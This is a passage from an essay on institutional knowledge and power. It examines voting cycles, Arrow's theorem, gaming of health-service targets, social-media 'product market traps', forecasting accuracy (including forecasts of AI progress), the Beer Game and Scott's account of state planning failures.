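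Real electorates seem to be close enough to this pattern to avoid cycles. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries to infer how voters ranked the parties or candidates. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it vanished when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. They think the likely reason is that people judge parties mainly by one or a few ideological conflicts. A cabinet that weighs electricity, fish and housing at once is more exposed to cycles, since a stable majority winner is much harder to guarantee when the options differ in several ways. Condorcet cycles may therefore have little effect on who governs but a larger one on the government's decisions.

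### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine people's rankings, and a cabinet might hope to find a better one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method meets five conditions, each of which looks modest. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out, the method must:

- work for any combination of individual rankings;
- always rank the options for the group, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle;
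- put one option above another if everybody prefers it;
- have no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always become the group's;
- rank any two options by looking only at people's preferences between those two.

With three or more options, every method breaks at least one of these conditions. Majority voting breaks the second, as it did in the ministers' case.

A points system avoids cycles but breaks the last condition. If each minister gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and none to her third, all three policies get 3 points. But if the energy minister loses faith in the walls and ranks them last, moving gets 4 points, the dam 3 and the walls 2. Moving is now ahead of the dam, although no minister has changed her mind about which of those two is better. Voters can also help their favourite by dishonestly ranking its strongest rival last.

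Arrow's theorem shows that every method fails for some possible combination of rankings, but the election surveys suggest that people's actual rankings seldom cause trouble. The political scientist William Riker concluded from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, which is more than it proves. Groups can still make decisions by drawing lots, taking turns or following a fixed order of votes, though the result may then depend as much on the procedure as on anyone's preferences.

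Arrow also assumed that the method uses only rankings and ignores how strongly people feel, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. If the cabinet somehow knew that the fisheries minister would suffer ten times as much from losing as either colleague, it would have a reason to choose the walls. But ministers who knew that strong feelings counted would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

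### Targets in place of wants

Most institutions adopt targets rather than look for a method of combining preferences that satisfies Arrow's conditions. With a maximum waiting time, for example, thousands of hospital staff know what to do first, whether or not they and their ministers agree about what a health service is for.

In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) studied England's star ratings for public health care organisations, which the Department of Health published every year from 2001. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted most, and managers whose organisations did badly risked losing their jobs.

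The reported results were impressive. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using them. Since 1996, ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. A year after the target became central to the star ratings, even the worst service managed nearly 70%. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they provide a rough comparison. According to official figures, in March 2003 virtually nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

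Bevan and Hood pointed out that when a target is reported as met, ministers cannot tell which of four things has happened. The service may be doing well in every respect, or doing well on what the target measures and badly on everything else. Staff may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed it and altered the figures.

There was evidence of all these problems. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of emergency patients spending less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported this. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours did not start until they came in. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments,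 which had no target. Over two years at least 25 patients lost their vision as a result.

The targets still probably did some good. Auditors found that shorter emergency waits had made patients more satisfied. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE summary of Bevan's research, had no doubt that the system cut waiting times sharply. Bevan and Hood were more cautious because nobody had systematically checked the figures, but they also thought the alternatives to targets had serious problems.

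The eye hospital shows how an institution can act on a priority that none of its members holds. Any doctor, manager or minister involved would presumably have said that saving a patient's sight mattered more than seeing a new patient promptly. But the target covered only new appointments, and careers depended on meeting it. Teaching the staff to better understand what they wanted would not have helped the 25 patients.

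### Products that people use but would rather nobody had

Institutions also infer what people want from what people buy and use. The Facebook users in the earlier experiment may have asked for so much money to leave partly because their friends were staying. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to separate the value of using a platform from the harm of being left out.

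Their experiments in 2023 involved more than 1,000 US college students. First, students who used TikTok or Instagram said how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. Next, they said how much they would need if the researchers had also offered the other participating students at their university money to deactivate. Finally, they valued a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students, including their own. They could ask for money to accept this plan or give up money to make it happen.

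The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would draw a payment at random, and a selected student would get the offer only if her answers showed she would accept that amount. Asking for more could not raise the payment but could lose her the offer.

| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
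| The student, when others have offers to leave too | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating students | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first figure, which is the one a market reveals, makes TikTok and Instagram look valuable. But *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to be rid of the platform for everyone. Including non-users, who were keener still, raised the average payment to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

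This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student's well-being is 0 if TikTok does not exist, −10 if everyone else uses it and she does not, and −4 if she uses it too. Once the others have joined, joining raises her well-being from −10 to −4, so she joins. A company that looks only at her choice sees a gain of 6, but she is 4 worse off than if the app had never existed. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked users who wished the platform did not exist why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out, which 40% gave for TikTok and 76% for Instagram.

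When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, whose users lose little if others stop using them, the students placed a large positive value on keeping the apps for everyone. Only 5% said they would prefer a world without them, so the students were not simply hostile to technology.

The exact sums are less certain. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused seem to have liked the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. The researchers had promised to carry out the collective plan only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Students thought there was roughly a 45% chance of this for Instagram. College students may also fear being left out more than older people do.

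The Instagram results also raise the ministers' problem again. A government that averaged what users would pay to have the platform removed would remove it. If it counted the users willing to pay, it would keep the platform, because they were a minority. If it asked those same users whether they would prefer a world without Instagram, 57% would say yes. Looking beyond market demand gives a better picture of what the students want, but someone still has to decide how to combine their answers.

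How much people value the alternatives to a product also depends on whether others leave it too. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps much more if a US ban made everyone leave TikTok than if they were the only ones to leave. A regulator who studied only people leaving individually would underestimate how good the alternatives could become if everyone left.

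### Whether preferences are too thin a record

Targets and market demand both leave out the reasons behind what people choose. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes preferences an inadequate guide for both AI systems and institutions. In one of its examples, a person wants meaningful connection with others. More information about what she wants is lost at each step as the software that recommends posts to her records engagement, the company that owns it reports daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue.

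A ranking of preferences does not record the reasons behind them. If a woman ranks her career above her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. If one group ranks free speech above the moderation of harmful posts and another does the reverse, the rankings make this look like a difference in taste, though the groups might have made progress by discussing why each thing matters. Edelman and colleagues also object to values written as plain text, such as an instruction that an AI system should be helpful. If a student asks the system for the answers to a take-home exam, the word "helpful" does not determine whether it should supply them.

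One proposal is to use thick models of value, which record what a value is about, why people hold it and how it relates to their other values. Such a model is meant to work like a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without dictating what they say. In one early version, an AI interviewer asked people how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. A simple poll would have divided them into two camps, so the interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a good answer, such as whether it was kind or supportive.

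Stating reasons could have helped in both earlier cases. If the health service had recorded that quick appointments matter because patients can lose their sight while they wait, cancelling follow-ups would have looked like a failure. If the cabinet knew that the fisheries minister objected to the dam only because of the fish, engineers could design a dam that fish can pass. She might then rank it above moving the families, which would end the cycle.

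Someone must still decide what counts as a value and what is merely a habit, a slogan or an addiction. Edelman and colleagues want rules that do not favour any one idea of a good life, but a person who can dismiss other people's choices as mere habit has considerable power over the result, as does a chair who sets the order of votes. They also admit that thick models are so far mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

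### Getting by without a shared aim

It may be a mistake to expect an institution to have wants of its own. The economist James Buchanan criticised Arrow in 1954 for expecting groups to be consistent in a way that makes sense only for individuals. On this view, voting and bargaining exist because people want different things. The fisheries minister might accept the dam if the energy minister pays for a new hatchery out of her budget. They can make this deal without agreeing on what the valley is for.

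Buchanan saw merit in shifting majorities because they let a society try one policy, learn from it and replace it with another. Barbaro and Kurella note a similar argument that cycles protect minorities from permanent rule by one majority. The housing minister, for example, loses this vote but has a fair chance of finding an ally for a later one.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a government must have a single ranking before it can govern well. It is a weaker reply to the problems of traps and targets, because bargaining only takes account of people who are able to bargain. Students who would all prefer to leave TikTok together cannot easily make a binding deal with one another, and the eye patients had no say when officials chose the target.

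Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that people's lives have improved despite deep conflicts of value because institutions were slow and only loosely connected, which let incompatible aims coexist for decades. They fear that advanced AI will speed up decisions and tie institutions together until these conflicts must be resolved immediately. This is plausible, but they support it with historical examples and do not measure how much delay a society needs. They also cite Arrow's theorem to argue that humanity has no coherent objective, but the theorem cannot prove this.

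### Whether premise 1 is stronger for institutions

Premise 1, about not knowing what one wants, is probably truer of institutions than of people. A woman who noticed that her preferences formed a cycle, because she preferred the dam to the walls, the walls to moving, and moving to the dam, could reconsider one of them. The cabinet can't resolve its cycle this way, because none of its members has made a mistake. They also already know each other's rankings, so learning more about them would not help. But cycles are probably a small part of the problem. Institutions more often go wrong by acting on a target or a sales figure that differs from what their members or customers want, and they can do so for years because people's pay and careers depend on the number.

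This kind of mistake is often easier to correct than a person's ignorance of what she wants. Someone who mispredicts her feelings may have nobody to ask, but the English health service could have asked its eye patients, who knew they wanted to keep their sight. Institutions can also open themselves to inspection, which few people do. In 2000 St George's, a hospital trust in London, suspended its own heart and lung transplants after twice drawing attention to poor results. Auditors and a parliamentary committee exposed much of the manipulation of waiting times, but only after patients had been harmed.

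## How well people understand the systems they act on

An institution that knows what it wants can still fail if its actions do not have the effects it expects. Premise 2 is that people do not understand well how the world works. Understanding a system can mean at least three things: being able to explain it, to predict what it will do, or to predict what will happen if someone interferes with it. People are better at some of these than at others, and powerful institutions most need to predict the effects of their own interference.

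### Explaining, predicting and intervening

An engineer can explain a valley's floods if she can describe how rain, soil and the shape of the river produce them. She can predict them if she can say how likely a flood is this spring. She knows what a dam would do if she can say how it would change the floods and the fishery. Each ability can exist without the others. Seismologists can explain earthquakes but cannot say when the next one will strike. People can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but they cannot prevent it by moving the needle. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind found that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, but nobody could explain why until the twentieth century.

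Data that support good predictions can mislead someone who wants to intervene. Suppose a country has 100 towns on dangerous rivers and 100 on calm ones.

| River | Towns with a flood wall | Yearly chance of a flood with a wall | Towns without a wall | Yearly chance of a flood without a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 30% | 20 | 60% |
| Calm | 10 | 2% | 90 | 4% |

A wall halves a town's risk of a flood whether or not its river is dangerous. But most walls are on dangerous rivers, so on average a town with a wall has a 27% chance of a flood and a town without one has a 14% chance. An insurer who knows only whether a town has a wall should charge walled towns more, but a minister would be wrong to conclude that walls cause floods. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the insurer needs P(flood | wall), the chance of a flood in towns that already have walls, which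 is 27%. The minister needs P(flood | do(wall)), the chance of a flood if someone builds walls everywhere, which is 16%.

A farmer who takes the weather as given can manage with predictions, as an insurer can. The more of the world an institution can change, the more it needs to know what its actions will cause, as a minister does. Its actions may also change the behaviour that produced its data, as the economist Robert Lucas argued about economic policy in 1976. If new flood walls lead families to build houses closer to the river, past records will understate the damage when a wall fails.

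### The feeling of understanding

People often think they can explain things they can't. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The students then wrote step-by-step accounts of how some of the devices work and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and stayed low after they tried to answer a question that required real understanding, such as how to pick the lock. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The first group was only 16 graduate students at Yale, but ratings also fell among undergraduates there and at a less selective university.

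The students' overconfidence depended on the kind of knowledge. Their ratings fell much less when they had to name capital cities than when they had to explain how devices work, and hardly fell at all when they had to describe a familiar procedure or the plot of a film. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that when people can see a device's parts, they mistake what they could work out by looking at it for something they already know.

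Philip Fernbach and colleagues found the same illusion of understanding about public policy in 2013, when they asked Americans to explain how measures such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. They also reported that trying to explain a policy made people's opinions of it more moderate, but later replications did not find this. An institution can employ people who understand its policies, just as someone who does not know how a toilet works can call a plumber, so the illusion is a problem mainly for leaders who do not realise they need to ask.

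### Predicting events

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts typically gave probabilities for three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth rate staying about the same, rising or falling.

Tetlock's experts did little or no better than someone who gave every possibility the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. They beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but specialists were no more accurate than experts from other fields. People who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who fitted everything into one big theory. Tetlock has since complained that readers remember only the comparison with chance. The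 experts had some ability to predict the near future, but their accuracy fell towards chance at around five years.

From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament to find out whether anyone could do better. Most questions were about events within the next year. The tournament scored each forecast by its squared difference from the outcome, known as the Brier score, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. It gave some of them about an hour's training in probability, put some into teams, and gave more weight to the forecasts of those with good records. According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), the project beat the average forecast of a control group by 60% in the first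 year and 78% in the second. The best 2% of volunteers, whom the team called superforecasters, mostly stayed near the top in later years, which luck alone would not explain.

Tetlock's experts forecast poorly partly because of how their forecasts were produced. Choosing good forecasters, giving them practice and averaging their answers improves forecasts of events a few months away, when forecasters soon learn whether they were right. The tournament that showed this did not test whether they can predict events ten years ahead.

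Its questions were also mostly about single events, while governments often need to know how a whole society will change. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative gave teams of researchers more than three years of monthly US data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast the next 12 months. The baselines were the historical average, a random walk (which assumes that future changes will be as haphazard as past ones), a straight-line trend, and the average forecast of 802 members of the public.

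The social scientists beat all three statistical baselines on only one measure, people's openly stated associations between gender and careers, and beat the public on four measures. In a second round six months later, with newer data and 120 teams, they beat all three baselines on five. Teams did better if they had studied the topic, combined several disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data. The first year of a pandemic was hard to predict, which partly excuses the scientists, but a government is likely to want their advice most when old patterns have broken down.

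### Forecasts of AI progress

Anyone who decides how to use or regulate AI has to guess what it will soon be able to do. Some early guesses were far too high. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recent forecasters have tended to guess too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score an AI would achieve within a year on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They expected about 13%, and the result was about 50%.

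The largest test so far began in 2022, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about dangers to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Four of those questions concerned tests of AI, and the forecasters had given low probabilities to the results that AI achieved.

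| Test | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 2.3% chance sometimes happens, so no single row proves that the forecasters were wrong. The rows are also not independent, because general progress in language models contributed to all four results, so they are better evidence of one large surprise than of four separate ones. Still, the superforecasters were the most surprised, and AI has continued to improve quickly since.

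The same people expected too much of climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts predicted 600,000, but the machines removed 10,000. The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI but further off on climate technology, perhaps because they expect fast progress in their own fields.

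Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individually they did not beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, though it still did not beat the trend formula.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so a good short-term record gave little guidance on how dangerous AI will be. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not substantially change either group's views. The next large group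 of forecasting questions will not be settled until 2030.

### Predicting what an intervention will do

Researchers test knowledge of interventions by asking experts to predict the results of experiments. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman and colleagues, 2021) compared 53 ways of getting members of an American gym chain to exercise more. The 61,293 participants had signed up for a programme to build an exercise habit. For four weeks, most received a mix of messages and small rewards, while a control group received nothing. About 45% of the interventions increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%, and 8% had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. The most effective intervention gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout.

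The researchers also asked outside observers to predict the effects. According to Inverse's *Habit Forming*, there were 547 observers, including practitioners of behavioural science, public health academics and lay people. Their predictions were "9.1 times too optimistic" and had no robust correlation with the results, according to the study as quoted in Timmerman Report's *Beware of the expert fallacy but don't fall into the cynicism trap* (2022). The excessive optimism is hard to dispute. But the failure to rank the interventions is weaker evidence, as Collins (2022) points out in *Megastudy scepticism*, because each observer judged only three of the 53 and so had little chance to compare them, and most of the interventions had effects too similar for the experiment itself to distinguish.

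A later experiment gave forecasters a fairer test. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes a trial of 22 different text messages about flu vaccination, involving nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy customers. The messages raised vaccinations by an average of 2.1 people per hundred compared with no message. A group of 24 academics had expected 4.5. The scientists who designed the messages underestimated the gain by about a quarter, and their predictions for particular messages did not correlate with the results. Collins notes that lay people, who saw the full set of messages, did best. They estimated the average gain about right, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the results. But neither the scientists nor the lay people foresaw which message would work best.

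Experts did better in *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017). Nearly 10,000 people took part in an online experiment, alternately pressing two keys for ten minutes under 18 different incentives, such as payment by results, delayed payment or comparison with others. DellaVigna and Pope told 208 academics the results for three of the incentives and asked them to predict the other 15. The average of their forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. Averaging just five forecasts also improved accuracy a lot. Professors with more citations did no better than others. Students and online workers ranked the incentives as well as the academics did, but were worse at predicting how many points people would score.

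Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared these and other forecasts, from 640 behavioural scientists in all, with very simple rules. In the key-pressing experiment, a rule that assumed people respond only to the size of the payment did about as well as the typical academic. In the gym and flu studies, predicting that nothing worked would have been more accurate than the scientists' forecasts. The same was true of 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that try to change behaviour through small changes such as rewording a letter. The 237 forecasters expected these trials to raise the desired behaviour by 5.0 percentage points on average, but the true figure was 1.6. The most experienced forecasters also overestimated the effect, but by less.

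Experts may overestimate such effects partly because the research they learned from overestimates them too. In another of the studies, 76 psychologists gave published findings an average 54% chance of replicating, but only about 32% did. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* attempted to replicate claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and succeeded for about half of them. Cancer research has a similar problem. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, experts forecast the results of five attempts to repeat laboratory findings. All five attempts failed, but only 20% of the forecasts about statistical significance pointed towards failure.

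These experts were rarely wrong about whether an intervention would help or harm. Their mistakes were mostly about how much it would help, which can be serious when a government has to choose between policies. Bowen cites a study in which policymakers supported a carbon tax less if they could choose a nudge instead. They moved back towards the tax when they learned how little the nudge would achieve.

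### When actions take time to work

In the gym and flu studies, forecasters judged a single action whose effects appeared within weeks. Managers usually make a series of decisions, and may have to make the next one before they see the results of the last. The standard demonstration is the Beer Game, which teachers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have used for decades. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. A case of beer in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs $1, so the players should keep stocks low without running out.

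In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed the 11 games, out of 48, that had reliable records. The 44 players in those games included students and senior executives. Customers ordered four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. But on average the factory's orders rose to a peak of 32 cases before collapsing. The teams' costs were ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule that used only the information available to the players.

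An invented example shows how the delay causes this. A factory manager is 30 cases short of the stock she wants, and new beer takes three weeks to arrive. Each week she orders enough to replace what she sells, plus two-thirds of whatever she is still short. She ignores beer she has ordered but not yet received.

| Week | Extra cases that arrive | Stock compared with target | Extra cases she orders |
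|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 short | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 30 short | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 short | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 short | 7 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 over | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | 30 over | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 37 over | 0 |

Her first order was sensible. In week 2 her shelves look just as empty, so she orders the same 20 extra cases again, and again in week 3. By the time the first delivery arrives, she has 40 more cases on the way. She ends up further above her target than she was below it. If she had subtracted the beer on order from the shortage, she would have used the same two-thirds rule to order 20 extra cases, then 7, 2 and 1, which add up to the 30 she needed. Sterman compares the mistake to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, because he is still hungry.

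The factory manager of a team called Grizzly did almost exactly this. The distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases a week, and the factory's rose from 4 to 50. The factory's stock later reached 69 cases, by which time the distributor wanted only about five a week. The factory manager of another team, Suds, faced a worse shock, with the distributor's orders peaking at 50 cases. But this manager took full account of the beer on order and stopped in time, so the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's. The average player was closer to Grizzly's manager, and gave beer on order about a third as much weight as beer in stock.

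After the game, most players blamed the customers. When the organisers asked them to sketch what customers had ordered, they usually drew a large rise followed by a fall, and some did not believe the true pattern. Many said better demand forecasts would have helped, but even perfect forecasts would not have stopped a player who ignored the beer already on order from ordering too much. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told all the players in their experiment how likely each level of demand was, and the swings in orders persisted. The players lacked an explanation of the system that included their own decisions.

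The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave people more power over simulated worlds and less information about how those worlds worked. In one simulation, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town with a watch factory. *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), on the blog Why Iraq Happened, recounts that many of them ruined the town while others ran it well. In another simulation, players had dictatorial powers over a fictional African region called Tanaland and six chances in ten years to revise their policies. They typically improved the food supply and medical care, so more children were born and fewer people died. Everything went well for the first three sessions, according to Terse Systems' *The Logic of Failure*, a summary of Dörner's book. But the population was growing beyond what the land could feed, and famine typically began in the 88th month.

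In the Beer Game, players acted too much because the results of their first actions came late. In Tanaland, early results misled the players because policies that would later cause a famine looked successful for years.

Dörner's simulations are weaker evidence than Sterman's game because they compare players with one another, not with a benchmark. A player may also fail because the designer's model of a town or a famine differs from the real thing. *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) defends simulations by arguing that people who study real disasters already know how they ended, which makes the mistakes look more obvious than they were. Dörner and Güss describe 24 types of error they observed, such as dealing with one small part of a problem in great detail, but do not say how common each is.

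### Whether the tests are too hard

People understand some systems well enough to build bridges that stay up, land aircraft safely and make vaccines that work, so the experiments may exaggerate human ignorance. Scientists run experiments when they do not know the answer, so a test that asks experts to predict new experiments leaves out most of what they know. There would be little reason to ask 237 forecasters whether people will buy less of something when its price doubles. Bowen concedes that the questions were probably exceptionally difficult for this reason.

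Real managers also have more time and information than Beer Game players do. Sterman found it implausible that they forget their own orders. But in many industries they cannot see what everyone else has ordered. A developer knows which office blocks she is building but not how many her rivals have planned, so they may all respond to the same shortage and leave the city with empty offices. This is a small example of the dispersed knowledge that the economist Friedrich Hayek thought no central planner could gather. American production from 1947 to 1987 followed the same pattern as the game, with larger swings in raw materials than in consumer goods. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because other things could also cause the swings.

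Engineering and medicine owe their success far more to testing than to people's ability to foresee results unaided. Engineers try out materials and prototypes, reuse designs that have worked, and add a margin of safety in case they are wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but in a randomised trial of about 1,500 patients, published in 1991, 63 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 taking a placebo. Doctors could predict which patients were at risk and explain why the drugs ought to help, but they were wrong about what the drugs would do, and they found this out by testing them.

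Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled firefighters, agreed in 2009 on when to trust an expert's intuition. The situation must have regular patterns, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through practice and feedback. Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They forecast every day and soon find out whether they were right. When they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Many institutional decisions also meet these conditions. A pharmacy chain that sends vaccination reminders to hundreds of thousands of people can count the vaccinations within months and send a better message the next year.

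People understand much less when an action is new, its effects take years to appear, and those it affects change their behaviour in response. Many of the largest things governments do are like this. Duckworth and Milkman note that researchers can more easily assign people at random to messages and small rewards than to laws and policies, so the best evidence about interventions tends to concern the weaker ones. Governments can sometimes learn more by acting in stages. In the late 1990s, when Mexico began paying poor families to keep their children in school, it started in randomly chosen villages and compared them with villages that had to wait. But it could not have tested a war or a new currency this way.

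## When power makes ignorance more harmful

Premise 4, that beyond some point more power increases harm faster than it increases repair, is not true in every case. An institution with only a rough idea of what to do can still do more good as it gains power.

### When a rough aim is good enough

Suppose a valley is 10 units from its best possible state, and its loss is the square of that distance, or 100. The government misjudges what is best and aims for a point 3 units short of it. If the government has no power, the loss stays at 100. If it can get halfway to its aim, the distance falls to 6.5 and the loss to about 42. If it has full power, it reaches its aim and the loss falls to 9. Each increase in power helps here, even though the government remains just as ignorant.

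The result depends on how bad things were at the start. If the valley had been only 2 units from its best state, the same government with the same wrong aim would have raised the loss from 4 to 9. A crude policy can therefore do a lot of good in a town with no clinic or clean water, but harm a town where most things already work.

The damage in this model is also limited, because the government stops once it reaches its aim, and extra power then makes no difference. The model leaves out side effects that grow as the government does more.

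### When mistakes outgrow gains

In a second invented example, a change of size s brings a net benefit of 4s − 0.5s². The first term is the gain the government intended, and the second is unintended harm. Doubling the change doubles the gain but quadruples the harm. Harm might grow like this because the surroundings can absorb a small mistake but not a large one. If one village cuts down its trees, seeds blow in from the next wood and the villagers can buy timber elsewhere, but if the whole country does so, no woods are left nearby to provide seeds or timber.

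How much a government's ignorance matters depends on how large a change it can make. The net benefit is greatest, at 8, when the change has size 4. At size 8 the harm cancels the gain, and at size 16 the net benefit is −64.

| | Can make changes up to size 3 | Can make changes up to size 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the side effects | Chooses 3, net 7.5 | Chooses 4, net 8 |
| Thinks there are none | Chooses 3, net 7.5 | Chooses 16, net −64 |

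Ignorance makes no difference to the weak government, because it runs out of power before the side effects matter much. The strong government loses 72 because it doesn't know when to stop, and its power would not be a danger to it if it did.

Even an ignorant government could stop in time if it acted in stages and measured the results. If it moves in steps of 2, the net benefit is 6 after the first step, 8 after the second and 6 after the third, so it can see that it went too far and step back. But if each result takes three more steps to arrive, the government will be at size 12, with a net benefit of −24, when it learns that size 6 was a mistake. Players of the Beer Game made the same error when they kept ordering before their first deliveries came. Karl Popper argued for reforming society in small steps for similar reasons.

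The hazard therefore arises only if the harm from mistakes grows faster than the gains and the actor does not notice in time. It also matters whether the actor can reverse or repair the damage, since error correction requires this as well as noticing the mistake. If harm grew only in proportion to the gain, as in a net benefit of 4s − 3s, larger changes would always be better. We therefore can't tell from algebra alone whether premise 4 is true, because that depends on how real institutions behave.

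### Scott's four conditions

The political scientist James C. Scott tried to explain why some states' plans to improve people's lives ended in disaster. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), argued that the worst cases combined four conditions:

1. The state simplifies nature and society so that officials can see and manage them, with maps, registers, standard measures and fixed surnames. Scott called this legibility.
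2. Its leaders hold a "high-modernist" ideology, meaning great confidence that science and technical planning can redesign human life.
3. The state is authoritarian, and is willing and able to use force to carry out the design.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

Scott, quoted in Angry Bear's *Book Review and Analysis* (2025), writes that legibility provides the capacity for large-scale social engineering, the ideology provides the desire, the authoritarian state provides the determination, and a weak civil society provides level ground to build on. In the second example above, legibility and force would let the state make larger changes. The ideology would hide the side effects, and civil society's silence would delay news of them.

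Scott's opening example is German scientific forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters replaced mixed woods with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew very well, partly because it lived off soil that the old forest had built up. The second did much worse, and by then about a century had passed. The foresters had recorded timber in their tables but not the undergrowth, insects and fungi it depended on.

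In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *High Modernism* (2014), Scott described state simplifications as vital to welfare and freedom as well as useful to a despot. A government has to count its people to send them pensions or vaccines. The ordering becomes dangerous when it is combined with the other conditions.

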